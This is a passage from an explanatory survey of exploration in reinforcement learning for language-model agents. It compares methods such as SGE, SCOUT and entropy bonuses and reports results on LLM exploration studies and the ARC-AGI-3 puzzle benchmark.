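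On hard coding problems, the base model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. After training, SGE solved 73% per attempt, and the best competing method solved 64%. Neither an entropy bonus nor a version of random network distillation exceeded the base model's 69%. SGE also did better than GRPO in all four settings on problems the agents had not trained on. On the phone tasks, for example, SGE solved 36.7% and GRPO solved 21.9%.

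The comparison with the base model slightly favors SGE. The base model's 2,048 attempts were independent, while SGE could learn from failed strategies and error messages during training. With the same feedback, the base model might have solved more than 69%. SGE also depends on a model that can generate useful strategies, and it barely helped one with 600 million parameters. Each strategy covers only one action, so unlike posterior sampling, SGE doesn't make the agent follow one plan for a whole episode.

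### Sending a small network ahead

Large language models explore slowly because each token takes billions of calculations. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) use small "scout" networks for the first stage of exploration. The scouts learn a game with DQN or PPO, and a program converts the better scout's games into text. The language model trains on these examples, then continues with its own reinforcement learning.

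A model with 3 billion parameters trained with this method, called SCOUT, averaged a score of 0.86 on six kinds of task, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and sliding-block puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model from 2025 without this training, scored 0.60. SCOUT also used about 60% fewer GPU hours. In Sudoku, the model's score rose from 0 to 0.29 after training on the scout's games, and to 0.97 after its own reinforcement learning. The scout's games covered enough of the task for ordinary training to work.

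The scouts themselves explore by dithering, but much faster. They can master a game that has few actions and frequent useful rewards, but they would also fail on a large deep-sea grid.

The methods differ mainly in how much of an answer one random choice can determine, and in what the model learns when every answer in a group fails.

| Method | What a random choice settles | What it learns if a whole group fails |
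|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | One token | To keep its token choices varied |
| Representation-based bonus | One token, but the bonus compares whole answers | To write answers unlike the others |
| DEEP-GRPO | One token, starting from a late point | How to finish, if a continuation succeeds |
| SGE | The approach to one action | Which strategies to avoid in later attempts |
| SCOUT | One move by a small network | Nothing, but the scout's examples make this less likely |

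Unlike an agent with optimistic values or posterior samples, none of them estimates what a sequence of actions would reveal and plans for it.

### Language-model agents in unfamiliar places

A trained model can also explore without changing its weights, by reasoning about what it has seen. Early tests were discouraging. In *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025) placed models in grids of rooms with hidden rewards and told them to gather information. To separate exploration from the use of knowledge, they calculated how much reward a perfect planner could collect from what the agent had seen. Any gap between that amount and the best possible return was due to poor exploration.

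On average, GPT-4o saw 54% of the rooms and Claude 3.5 Sonnet saw 58%, while an agent that moved at random saw 69%. Only o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length, came close to full coverage, with 88%. Coverage fell as the grids grew. These models date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

Newer models explore better. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents 100 steps in three text-based worlds without telling them what the task would be. GPT-4.1, from early 2025, reached 49.3% of the checkpoints that marked useful discoveries, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, reached 89.5%. A second, fixed model then used what each agent had found to carry out tasks. Its success rate rose by 2.0 points with GPT-4.1's findings and by 8.6 points with Claude Opus 4.5's. *Look Before You Leap* also found that reinforcement learning aimed only at completing tasks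 can make an agent worse at exploring.

The best-known current test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes games in which the agent sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but gets no rules, no stated goal and no rewards along the way. The score compares the number of actions the agent uses on each level with the number people need when they first play, so an agent that solved a level by trying actions at random would score very low.

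The best official score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. Much of the later progress came from the *harness*, the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and available actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 scored about three times as high when it kept its earlier reasoning and could condense a long history instead of losing it. Without that memory, an agent has to make a new plan after every move, which resembles posterior sampling with a new draw at every step.

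Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything they had observed, and use it to plan their next moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, this method scored 99% on the public games. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with a different agent system. A special harness is no longer essential for a good score. ARC Prize reported in September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on non-public games with the standard harness. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a special setup by December.

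Current agents can therefore explore an unfamiliar game about as efficiently as people do, at least when they have a good memory and a way to test their ideas. It is less clear how often this requires deep exploration. A player who sees something that looks like a key can guess that it opens a door, and can check this without a long search. Such guesses are useless in a deep sea with scrambled labels. The ARC-AGI-3 score also combines exploration with planning and perception, whereas the method of Grams and colleagues would separate them.
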